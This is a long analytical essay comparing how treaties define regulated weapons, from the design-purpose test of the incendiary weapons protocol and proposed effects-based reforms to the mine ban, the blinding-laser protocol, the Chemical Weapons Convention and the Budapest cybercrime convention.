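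The most likely reason for the narrow definition is that a total ban needed one. A broad definition would have taken flares and smokescreens away from every army, and few governments would have signed. This can't be the whole explanation, since states that wanted much weaker rules used the same definition. But if it is part of the explanation, the ban's supporters gave up on covering smoke shells and still didn't get the ban. The treaty's definition is narrow enough for a total ban, but its rules still allow armies to drop napalm on soldiers.

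Accounts differ on how much support the ban had. In September 1979 a Mexican delegate said that most states favoured one. The American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, in *The Protocol on Incendiary Weapons* (1990), wrote that it had appeared to have "little support" at the preparatory conference. The 13 sponsors were well short of a majority of the 68 states at the 1979 session, but "little support" seems too dismissive, especially as a state could favour a ban without sponsoring a draft. The level of support may not have mattered, because the preparatory conference never agreed on a voting rule and in practice took its decisions without votes, so opponents did not need a majority to block the ban. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic blame Cold War pressures for the ban's failure.

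Indonesia's draft came closest to a test based on use. It exempted incendiaries "for purposes other than causing damage or injury", so it might not have exempted a phosphorus shell that gunners fired to burn people. But the shell would still have counted as incendiary only if its makers had designed it primarily to burn.

A small change in the smoke exemption may matter more today. The 1979 drafts exempted munitions with "secondary or incidental" incendiary effects, but by October 1980 only "incidental" remained. A shell designed first for smoke and second for fire fits "incidental" less well than "secondary", because a planned second function is hardly a by-product. The change therefore supports the argument that the definition covers some multipurpose munitions, such as the rounds that the British manual describes as designed to burn fuel dumps or make smoke. The evidence is weak, though,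 because the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Incendiary Weapons* (1980) does not explain why delegates dropped "secondary".

### Munitions that explode and burn

By 2 October 1980, eight days before the conference ended, the working group had agreed on the whole definition except the exemption for combined-effects munitions.

There is a good case for exempting them. A shell that punches a small hole in an aircraft or a tank may leave it working unless something also ignites the fuel or ammunition. The fire starts inside a target that the gunner may lawfully destroy anyway. Banning such shells would deprive armies of a very useful weapon and do little to protect civilians, who suffer far more from firebombs.

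The difficulty was to exempt these shells without also exempting firebombs. One proposal exempted munitions whose "principal effect" was fragmentation, penetration or blast and whose incendiary effect was secondary. Another delegation, which wanted to clear up technical ambiguities, suggested exempting munitions that produce such effects and "also produce incendiary effects". That would have exempted a firebomb with a modest explosive charge, and some delegations objected that it would weaken the protection of civilians. A compromise version restored the ranking of effects and described the incendiary effect as "additional". One delegation opposed any exemption because it considered these munitions incendiary weapons.

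The conference's Drafting Committee settled the definition in the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* (10 October 1980). The final wording keeps the word "additional" but no longer requires blast, penetration or fragmentation to be the principal effect. Instead, as in the thirteen-state draft, the test is what the designers meant the fire to hit.

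That limit does not depend on where the munition lands. The exemption's examples include explosive bombs, so Protocol III does not apply when an air force drops an explosive bomb with an added incendiary effect on a factory in a crowded city. Only the general law of war would restrict that attack, although Protocol III would forbid the same air force to drop napalm there.

### Thermobaric weapons

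Thermobaric weapons are a harder test of the exemption. They scatter fuel, often with powdered metal, and ignite it so that it burns with oxygen from the air. This produces a fireball and a blast wave that lasts longer than an ordinary explosive's, which makes the weapons especially deadly in bunkers, tunnels and buildings.

At the preparatory conference, Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a separate protocol on fuel-air explosives, a closely related type of weapon. It covered munitions that work by "shock waves caused by the detonation of a cloud" of a substance spread in the air, but would still have let armies use them where the aim was only to destroy objects, for example to clear minefields. Delegates discussed the idea briefly, ran out of time and recommended further study, and no protocol followed. The three sponsors evidently thought of the weapon as a blast weapon, since all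 three also supported the ban on incendiaries and would otherwise have had less need for a separate protocol.

A thermobaric warhead meets the part of Article 1 that concerns mechanism, so whether it counts as an incendiary weapon depends on its purpose. Most such warheads kill mainly by blast, so their makers did not design them primarily to set fires or cause burns, and the exemption for combined effects is irrelevant.

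Suppose, however, that engineers increased a warhead's heat to burn the people inside a bunker, while still relying mainly on blast. The warhead would no longer qualify for the exemption, because part of its fire would be designed specifically to burn people. But it still wouldn't meet the definition of an incendiary weapon, which covers only weapons designed primarily to burn. An army can therefore build a weapon with the secondary purpose of burning people and stay outside the protocol. To prevent this, the drafters would have had to add that munitions which fail the exemption's condition count as incendiary weapons.

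A weapon's name is a poor guide to whether it is incendiary under Protocol III. Russia's army calls its TOS-1, which fires thermobaric rockets, a "heavy flamethrower system", and Article 1 gives flamethrowers as its first example of an incendiary weapon. Judged by how its rockets kill, however, the TOS-1 is probably not incendiary. Critics of the protocol usually worry about the opposite case, in which a manufacturer chooses an innocent label to escape the rule.

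### The Mk 77 firebomb

A design test works best on a weapon with only one function. In March and April 2003, US Marine Corps aircraft dropped Mk 77 firebombs on Iraqi forces during the advance on Baghdad. The Pentagon at first denied using napalm. Officials later acknowledged using the Mk 77 but said it differed from napalm in its filling, a thickened kerosene-based fuel. The napalm used in the Vietnam War was a mixture of petrol, benzene and polystyrene.

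Under Article 1, the fuel's recipe makes no difference. The Mk 77 is a canister of thickened fuel with an igniter, and its only battlefield use is to burn things and people. In October 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Firebombs part of new arms ban* reported that the protocol covered napalm and "all other munitions that rely on fire to destroy". The Mk 77 fits that description. The protocol did not yet bind the United States, but the bomb would have counted as an incendiary weapon whatever it was called.

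A definition by ingredients is easier to get around, as the negotiators found when they tried to define "flame weapons" for stricter treatment. "Gelled hydrocarbon" would have covered both napalm and the Mk 77. Delegates then suggested adding pyrophoric compounds (substances that ignite on contact with air), unthickened hydrocarbons, and organometallic substances. One version had no chemical criteria and covered weapons "designed primarily to produce flame effects similar to those of napalm". The delegates never agreed on a wording, and the final protocol has no separate category for flame weapons.

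Critics who call the design test a loophole are only partly right. The test still works very well when a weapon's chemistry or name changes, but it is weak for multipurpose munitions, because the maker or the army can truthfully cite any of several purposes.

### The effects-based proposal

*Strengthening the Humanitarian Protections of Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* (2011), a memorandum to the treaty's member states, gives the fullest account of the alternative, a definition based on effects. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) wanted the protocol to cover munitions with "a strong tendency to create incendiary effects".

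They also wanted to narrow the smoke exemption. The protocol currently exempts smoke, illuminating and similar munitions if their incendiary effects are "incidental". They wanted to exempt these munitions only if the effects were "both minimal and incidental", and to bar armies from using them "intentionally as incendiary weapons". Human Rights Watch (2012) summarised the aim as a definition that "encompasses multipurpose munitions with incendiary effects", and presented it as a minimum for states that would not accept a complete ban.

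The main argument for the change is that the parent convention is about harm. Its full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", and a phosphorus burn is just as harmful when the shell was designed to produce smoke. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Incendiary Weapons Need For Stronger Law and a New Forum* (2025) describes the injuries from weapons inside and outside the definition as "similarly cruel". The 2011 memorandum also cites a 1994 guide for Australian commanders that repeats the protocol's design-based definition and then lists white phosphorus among incendiaries. Either the guide's writers misread the definition or they found the exemption too unnatural to remember.

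The memorandum's legal precedents are mixed. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", which is a test of effects, though a very general one. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also cite the International Court of Justice, which asked in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons whether a weapon's "prime, or even exclusive, effect is to poison or asphyxiate". That example weakens their case, because the court concluded that the rules on poison weapons did not cover nuclear weapons, despite the radiation. A test of prime effect would probably not cover phosphorus smoke shells either.

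### Would it cover every weapon that starts a fire?

The most serious objection to the proposal is that if any weapon that starts fires counts as incendiary, the protocol might cover most of an army's weapons, since high explosive sets buildings alight and tracers ignite dry grass. No major military power would accept such a protocol. The answer to this objection depends on a few limiting words.

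The changes that Human Rights Watch and IHRC asked for concern smoke, light and similar munitions, and seem to leave Article 1's exemption for combined effects alone. If that exemption stays as it is, ordinary high-explosive bombs and fragmentation shells remain outside the definition. But the exemption depends on what designers meant the fire to do, so the effects-based definition would still need a design test to exclude most of the world's ammunition. Without the exemption, only the words "strong tendency" would exclude an ordinary bomb, and an army would have to guess how often a bomb may start a fire before the tendency becomes strong.

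Tracers and flares raise a different problem, because the harm they do depends on where they fall. A flare that causes no damage on wet ground may start a wildfire on dry ground. An officer could not tell from the word "minimal" which flares in the store were exempt, so the rule would lose the main practical advantage of a design test.

States could solve this by measuring the munition instead of the damage, with limits on how many burning pieces it scatters, how hot they are, how long they burn and how far they spread. According to the memorandum, other 155mm smoke shells have "much less intense incendiary effects" than phosphorus shells, so a limit need not be very precise to separate the two. But the memorandum's discussion of the definition proposes no figures, and without them states would argue over the meaning of "minimal" instead of "primarily".

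The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows how such a rule might look. It defines a cluster munition by its design, as one "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions", but exempts munitions that contain only a few submunitions, each able to find a single target and disable itself if it fails to explode. Human Rights Watch and IHRC point out that the drafters chose these features because they "avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A manufacturer can still check for the features before production. An equivalent rule for incendiaries could keep "primarily designed" and exempt smoke munitions only below a stated level of burning. This would cover phosphorus shells without the uncertainty of a pure effects test.

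The proposed ban on using exempt munitions "intentionally as incendiary weapons" needs more work. Read literally, it would stop soldiers from firing tracers to ignite an isolated fuel dump, although Protocol III lets them burn the same dump with napalm. The ban was presumably meant to bring an exempt munition under the protocol's ordinary restrictions whenever someone uses it to burn a target. That would be sensible, but investigators would again have to prove what a gunner intended, which is what made Fallujah and Gaza so hard to judge. This problem would matter less than it does now, because the exempt munitions would be the ones that burn very little.

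### Sixteen years without an amendment

When the treaty was adopted in 1980, several states said they hoped to strengthen it at later conferences. The first review conference met 15 years later and concentrated on antipersonnel mines. The 2001 and 2006 conferences dealt with explosive remnants of war, anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions.

Incendiary weapons returned to the agenda of the treaty's members in 2010, after Israel used phosphorus in Gaza. From 2011 to 2021, the final reports of their meetings recorded concern about the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2016) asked that year's review conference to open substantive discussions in 2017 on whether the law was adequate. Members gave Protocol III its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, but Russia then blocked the item's renewal.

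At the next review conference, in 2021, Ireland proposed that the chair hold informal consultations on how states were applying the protocol and how to persuade more of them to join. Russia and Cuba objected, and because the treaty's members decide by consensus, either objection was enough to block the proposal. The International Human Rights Clinic (2022) described this as "a temporary setback", but by September 2026 members had not agreed to set aside time for Protocol III.

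Ireland's proposal would not have amended the protocol, but Russia and Cuba still refused to let the chair hold conversations about it. The lack of an amendment is therefore weak evidence that most governments are satisfied with the definition, and it is not evidence that they would adopt an effects-based one. Dozens of states have called for a reassessment, but a government that condemns phosphorus burns may still reject a rule that would restrict its own shells.

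Criticism has continued outside the formal meetings. Norwegian People's Aid (2024), a humanitarian organisation that held a closed meeting of military, legal, medical and other experts, called the definition "narrow and inaccurate". It is fair to call the definition narrow, but calling it inaccurate assumes that it was meant to describe every weapon that burns people, and the 1979 drafts show that even supporters of a ban did not want that.

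*Uncontrolled Burn*, a 2026 study by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic, relied instead on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and also appears in the convention's preamble. Under the clause, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty covers a case. The study argued that states should judge phosphorus munitions by those principles because the munitions fall outside Protocol III, and that they do not meet them.

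One could reply that the clause is for cases the drafters did not deal with, whereas the negotiators of Protocol III discussed phosphorus burns and then deliberately exempted smoke munitions. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful at all. Britain told the International Court of Justice in the nuclear weapons case that the clause could not do so by itself. The two organisations avoid most of this difficulty because they use the clause to argue for new law. This is a reasonable moral case for reform, but it does not help anyone draft the definition.

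They asked the Seventh Review Conference to set aside time to discuss whether the protocol's definitions and rules are adequate. *Seventh CCW Review Conference*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the conference for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva but reports no decision on Protocol III. Unless the conference agreed to something new, Protocol III last had its own agenda item in 2018.

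Human Rights Watch and the clinic have largely given up on consensus. They want states to take the subject to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which can vote, or to an independent meeting. States that negotiated separately could choose any definition they liked, and Russia could not block it, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined. Other states negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions this way, and the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it.

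## Mines, blinding lasers and chemicals: three other wordings

Governments faced Protocol III's drafting problem again in the 1990s, when they negotiated rules on land mines, blinding lasers and poisonous chemicals. Drafts on both mines and lasers used the words "primarily designed", but the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines and the protocol on blinding lasers both omit "primarily". The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies a chemical by its holder's reasons for having it, and has no design test for chemicals.

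### Why the mine ban dropped "primarily"

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. An anti-vehicle mine contains far more explosive and is meant for tanks and trucks. Armies often fit anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set the mine off when an enemy engineer tries to lift or disarm it. Only a person can trigger such a device, even though the mine's target is a vehicle.

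The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a protocol on mines, which its members revised in May 1996. The revised version, *Amended Protocol II*, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The official reason for including "primarily" was narrow. Germany and more than 20 other delegations stated that the word kept anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices out of the definition. Austria made the same point in a formal understanding of 1998, which the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank reproduces.

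But the word "primarily" can exempt much more than that. A footnote in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) records that the ICRC strongly opposed the word, fearing that a state could claim another "primary" purpose for a munition that was clearly an anti-personnel mine. For instance, an army might describe a small mine that explodes under a footstep as a device for bursting tyres.

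In late 1996, Austria copied the 1996 definition into its first draft of the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright. Governments that met in Vienna in February 1997 were about evenly split on keeping it. In March, Austria removed "primarily" and added an exception for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, borrowing the language of the German statement. Maslen and Herby, two ICRC officials who attended the final negotiations, describe these changes in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998).

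This was good drafting. "Primarily" exempts any mine for which someone can name a different main purpose, whereas the new text exempts only what the negotiators wanted to exempt. The exception is also narrow. Anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices do not count as anti-personnel mines "as a result of being so equipped", so the device alone does not bring a mine under the ban, but another feature, such as a tripwire, still can.

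Several governments tried to widen the exceptions at the final conference in Oslo in September 1997. The United States wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that protect anti-vehicle mines in mixed systems. Australia wanted to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. Delegates refused both, in Australia's case partly because they did not believe that any such mine existed. They also tightened the definition of an anti-handling device, which must respond to someone who tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. Some states took this to mean that a mechanism that a mere touch can set off does not count as an anti-handling device, because it would kill innocent passers-by.

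The Oslo procedure made this wording easier to get. Only governments that had already endorsed a ban could vote, and if consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. In the talks on incendiary weapons, by contrast, opponents could block a ban without a majority.

The Ottawa Convention also weakens the idea that a total ban needs a narrow definition. It forbids members to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, but defines them more widely than the 1996 protocol, which mostly restricts use. The United States, Russia and China stayed out as a result. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since withdrawn, leaving 162 parties, and Ukraine has indicated that it is suspending its obligations, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). These states wanted the mines themselves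 because they fear Russia or are fighting it, so a narrower definition would probably not have kept them in. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

### Sensitive fuses and the meaning of "designed"

The negotiators removed "primarily" but kept "designed", and members have argued ever since about how that word applies to anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses. These fuses include tripwires, which set off a mine when pulled, break wires, which set it off when snapped, and tilt rods, which are upright sticks that a passing vehicle pushes over. None of these takes much force. A German paper of 2003 put the pull needed for a tripwire at one to four kilograms. The tilt rod on the TMRP-6, a mine in Croatia's stocks, works at 1.3 to 1.7 kilograms, so a child could set off either.

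According to Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006), 24 members had said by May 2006 that the treaty bans any mine that a person can set off by an unintentional act. Britain, Denmark, France and Japan had said that it does not apply to anti-vehicle mines. Most members had taken no position.

The count oversimplifies the British position. Britain's statement appears in the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a collection of governments' views. The British delegation agreed that the treaty bans a mine if detonation by a person is "any part of the design purpose". It also called tripwires, break wires and tilt rods unacceptable on anti-tank mines. But it rejected the idea that "designed to" means the same as "capable of", because almost any munition might explode at a person's touch in some rare circumstance.

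The ICRC answered that "design" refers to how the mine's trigger is built, not to the maker's intent or the label on the mine, so if a person can easily set a mine off, that is a result of its design. Norway similarly argued that the mine's main purpose does not matter. The ICRC added that any other reading would have an absurd result, since it would forbid an army to maim someone with a small mine but allow it to do so with a much larger one.

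I find it hard to explain the 1997 change any other way. The 1980 protocol on undetectable fragments defines a weapon by its effects, so France was wrong to object that doing so contradicts international law.

Britain's worry still has some force. The ICRC says that a person must be able to set the mine off "easily" for the treaty to cover it, but that word is not in the treaty, and someone has to decide what counts as easy. New Zealand, which sided with the ICRC, conceded that the opposing argument "may have a literal basis". Some states have dealt with this by using numbers and lists. Canada held that a pressure fuse on an anti-vehicle mine should not respond to less than 150 kilograms. Zambia put the same figure in its 2003 statute, which also names tripwires and break wires. An inspector can check these features on the mine itself, without asking anyone what it is for.

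Sometimes an object's design shows what its makers expected. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* reports that one tilt rod from the former Yugoslavia has a hole for attaching a tripwire, which is strong evidence that its makers had tripwires in mind.

Without an agreed reading of the treaty, members have treated similar mines differently. Hungary withdrew 400,000 mines with tilt rods from service. Slovakia began destroying almost 9,000. Slovenia agreed that the treaty bans anti-vehicle mines that work like anti-personnel mines, but it still held 8,228 TMRP-6 mines with both pressure and tilt-rod fuses. The Czech Republic did not consider tripwires unlawful, and a Czech company offered mines with tripwires for sale. Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005) warned that some members were keeping mines for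 use and export that others had destroyed as anti-personnel mines.

### Lasers that blind as "one of their combat functions"

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and these beams can damage eyes. In the spring of 1995, two portable lasers that could be used to blind people deliberately were close to production or sale. Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. Its leaflet described injuring an enemy's eyes as "one of its major applications" and added that the beam could also ruin optical sensors. The rifle-mounted American Laser Countermeasure System had the "primary objective" of finding and jamming enemy optics. Doswald-Beck (1996) reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that it could also permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away, and that its planned uses did not exclude this.

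Sweden and the ICRC had proposed rules that did not depend on design. The ICRC's version prohibited blinding as a method of warfare. Several governments would not accept a ban on blinding that named no type of weapon, and in January 1995 the chairman of the preparatory talks circulated a draft that banned lasers "primarily designed to blind". The United States opposed any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

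That September, the Pentagon changed its policy and gave up lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and the American delegation proposed the same words for the protocol. Delegates in Vienna disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans thought it covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French thought it meant "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second use, and the British preferred "primarily".

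The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and it urged delegates to write the American meaning into the text. Delegates did so in Article 1 of Protocol IV, adopted in October 1995, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) give the same wording as a rule of customary law in *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)*.

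The two lasers of 1995 show why the words "one of" matter. Under "primarily", Norinco could have replied that its device was mainly for disabling sensors, and the American maker had already stated a different primary objective in its fact sheet. Under "one of their combat functions", Norinco's leaflet nearly amounts to an admission that blinding was one of them. The American laser is a harder case even under that wording, because failing to exclude a use is weaker evidence than designing for it. Investigators would have needed to see what the army had asked the engineers to build.

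A similar "one of" clause in Protocol III would settle the status of a phosphorus shell designed both to make smoke and to burn fuel dumps, because nobody would have to decide which function was primary. It would not change the status of a shell designed only to make smoke, however badly that shell burns people, because burning them is not one of its designed functions.

Article 2 of Protocol IV addresses unintended harm by requiring members to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their troops, whenever they use any laser system. Article 3 exempts from the ban any blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. A laser range-finder is therefore not banned, but the government using it still has a duty of care. Some delegates suggested informally that this duty could include buying eye-safe range-finders. Protocol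 III places no comparable duty on armies that fire smoke shells, and the general law of war governs that use instead.

The duty was stronger in the chairman's draft, which would have prohibited soldiers from using any laser against eyesight as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges, and they wanted the obligation to fall on states. Germany replied that the concern should be for the potential victims, but the British and American view prevailed.

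Article 1 also has a gap, because it protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. A soldier looking through binoculars has enhanced vision. Doswald-Beck argues that Article 3 could not justify blinding that soldier, since a laser does nothing to binoculars and the injury would be deliberate. She is right about Article 3, but its exception matters only if Article 1 covers the weapon. A laser designed solely to blind people through magnifying optics seems to fall outside Article 1, although the same beam would blind a naked eye at closer range.

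Delegates also had trouble defining the injury. They settled on a seriously disabling and irreversible loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 on the Snellen scale, which opticians use with letter charts. An eye specialist, Professor Marshall, had told them that this scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a figure so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one said that its weapons designers needed it. Even a design test requires a definition of the harm, and the negotiators chose a number they knew fitted the injury poorly.

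On 5 October 1995, the day delegates finished the text, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its device too. The protocol's wording does not fully explain these decisions. Doswald-Beck observes that governments were following its general aim rather than its exact terms, which seem to allow lasers against optics. Governments also gave up little by banning these weapons, because no army had yet used one in battle. Even so, the protocol bans only use and transfer. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

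### A chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose

A design test would work badly for poisons. Chlorine, for example, is an element, so nobody designed it. Factories make it in enormous quantities for plastics and for disinfecting water, but the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Because its main purpose is peaceful, a rule on chemicals "primarily designed" as weapons would never apply to it.

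The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, takes the opposite approach by treating every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as phosphorus smoke; and law enforcement. The rule also covers precursors, which the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, defines as any reactants that take part "at any stage" in making a toxic chemical.

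Because the criterion names no substances, it covers poisons that nobody had made in 1993, including any that AI models may design. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives this as one reason for the approach, and the fact that most toxic chemicals are potentially dual-use as the other. It says chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it deliberately to harm people or animals.

Suppose a city waterworks keeps twenty tonnes of chlorine in cylinders. Disinfecting water is a permitted purpose, chlorine is suitable for it, and twenty tonnes may be a few weeks' supply, so the chlorine is not a weapon. If an artillery unit with no water to treat keeps the same cylinders, it lacks that purpose. If a village pumping station holds enough for a city of a million, it has a permitted purpose but far more chlorine than that purpose requires. If the waterworks hands its cylinders to an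 air force that wants to drop them on a town, the gas is unchanged, but at that point it becomes a chemical weapon.

Quantity matters a great deal here because it is evidence of purpose that an inspector can check, by comparing a plant's stock of a chemical with what the plant uses in a month. The type of chemical is also evidence of purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, while a farm has no use for any.

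The convention returns to a design test for munitions and devices, which count as chemical weapons if they are "specifically designed" to harm people through the toxicity of the chemicals they release. An ordinary industrial gas cylinder does not meet that test, though one fitted with fins or a fuse may meet it. The chlorine inside an ordinary cylinder can still be a chemical weapon, because the convention counts chemicals and munitions as weapons "together or separately".

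### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The convention's members could not check everyone's reasons for holding toxic chemicals, so they drew up three lists, called schedules, to decide where inspectors should look first. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, explains that the negotiators chose the chemicals by their toxicity, their history in chemical warfare and their commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states developed or used "primarily" as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The word "primarily", which caused trouble elsewhere, is harmless here because a chemical left off Schedule 1 is still subject to the general purpose criterion.

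The lists determine how closely a holder is watched. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 contains poisons that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, another gas from the First World War. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. These declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of the plants. According to NACWC, the thresholds for inspection are generally ten times those for declaration. Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must also report, since they could switch to making weapons.

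Chlorine is on none of the schedules and is not an organic chemical, so a chlorine plant does not have to declare its chlorine to the OPCW and gets no routine inspections for it. This is probably because there is too much chlorine in too many places. A state that holds chlorine as a weapon must declare and destroy it, but that relies on the state to report itself.

Any member that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a challenge inspection, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW can also investigate alleged attacks, using a network of laboratories to analyse samples. According to WFUNA, these laboratories have to pass regular proficiency tests. After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, OPCW investigators took until January 2023 to conclude that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two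 cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people. The convention's definition clearly covered the attack, but the system of declarations had given no warning of it.

The general purpose criterion's main advantage over Protocol III is that it puts the burden of justification on whoever holds the chemical. Under Protocol III, critics of a smoke shell have to show that its makers designed it mainly to burn, while under the criterion the owner of a toxic chemical needs a permitted reason to have it. But this burden matters only where someone is entitled to ask for the reason. Inspectors regularly ask about scheduled chemicals, but usually nobody asks about chlorine, which is not scheduled, until it has killed people.

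The OPCW launched "know your customer" guidelines alongside its annual conference in 2026 to help chemical companies spot suspicious orders, as Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reports. The guidelines are only indicative, but they address a gap, because a chemical's status can change after a lawful sale.

### Incapacitating agents and the police

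A purpose test of this kind is only as strict as its list of permitted purposes, and one item on the convention's list has caused a long dispute. Members may use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Everyone agrees that this covers tear gas, but not whether it covers stronger drugs that act on the brain and make people unconscious.

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol that the health minister said was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the drug and the poor medical care that followed. Russia could argue that the convention allowed the use of the aerosol because ending a siege is law enforcement.

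The word "including" supports that argument, since it implies that law enforcement is wider than riot control. But the convention defines riot control agents as chemicals whose effects disappear shortly after exposure ends, and that definition would achieve little if the police could use any other toxic chemical. The requirement about types and quantities also counts against the Russian view, because nobody can control the dose that each person breathes in a crowded hall, and a drug that is safe for one hostage may kill another. Another worry is that an army could stockpile such drugs, and the equipment to spread them, by claiming they are for police use.

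In December 2021 the convention's members voted, with Russia and China opposed, that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision covers the method used in Moscow but leaves open other ways of delivering the same drugs, such as darts. During the 19 years it took to reach the decision, nobody seriously disputed what the drug was for. The dispute was over whether that purpose was allowed.

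### The wordings compared

The last column of the table applies each treaty's kind of test to weapons that start fires. The example is a phosphorus shell that its makers designed both to make smoke and to burn fuel dumps.

| Treaty | What it covers | Harm outside the main purpose | What it restricts | The same test applied to a smoke-and-fire shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol III (1980) | Weapons designed primarily to burn | Exempt if incidental, or if additional and meant for equipment | Some uses | Covered only if fire is the main purpose |
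| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Mines designed primarily for a person to set off | Exempt | Some uses and transfers | Covered only if fire is the main purpose |
| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Mines designed for a person to set off | Exempt for anti-handling devices, disputed for sensitive fuses | Use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer | Covered |
| Protocol IV (1995) | Lasers designed to blind, as the sole combat function or one of several | Exempt from the ban, but states must take precautions | Use and transfer | Covered |
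| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Toxic chemicals, unless held for a permitted purpose in fitting types and quantities | Depends on the holder's purpose | Use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer | Covered unless the army has a permitted purpose for it |

A shell designed only for smoke is harder to cover. The laser wording would exempt it, though armies would have to take precautions when they fired it. The Ottawa wording would cover it only on the ICRC's reading of "designed", under which a shell that scatters burning phosphorus over a wide area is designed to burn, regardless of what its makers intended. A rule modelled on the chemical treaty would depend on its drafters' list of permitted purposes. If they included smokescreens, an army could keep storing the shells, but it would have to justify the quantity and explain why it had not bought smoke shells that do not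 burn people.

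## Hacking tools and copy-protection breakers: the purpose test applied to software

Network administrators and computer criminals use many of the same programs. A program called nmap, for example, sends probes across a network and lists the computers that answer and the services they run. An administrator uses it to find a forgotten server that needs updating, and an intruder uses it to find a way in. Legislators who want to ban hacking tools have to separate them from ordinary software, and the main treaty on computer crime does this by design purpose, in almost the same words as Protocol III. American copyright law also applies a design test to programs that break copy protection, but adds two alternative tests. Court cases under that law show what judges accept as proof of a program's purpose.

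### The three scopes considered for the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in November 2001, requires members under Articles 2 to 5 to punish people who break into computer systems, intercept private data, damage data or seriously hinder a system. Article 6 covers making, selling, importing or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" to commit one of those offences. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report on the convention explains that demand for hacker tools can create a black market, so the law should act "at the source", as a 1929 treaty did against counterfeiting.

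Unlike the negotiators who dropped "secondary" from the incendiary weapons protocol in 1980, the drafters recorded why they chose their wording. They debated at length whether to cover only devices designed "exclusively or specifically" for crime, but decided this was too narrow because it could create "insurmountable difficulties of proof" and leave the article almost unusable. A defendant would only have had to name one lawful use. They also rejected covering every device, including those lawfully made and sold, because guilt would then have depended entirely on the accused's intent. They compromised by covering devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offence. The report adds that this "will usually exclude dual-use devices", but does not identify the exceptions.

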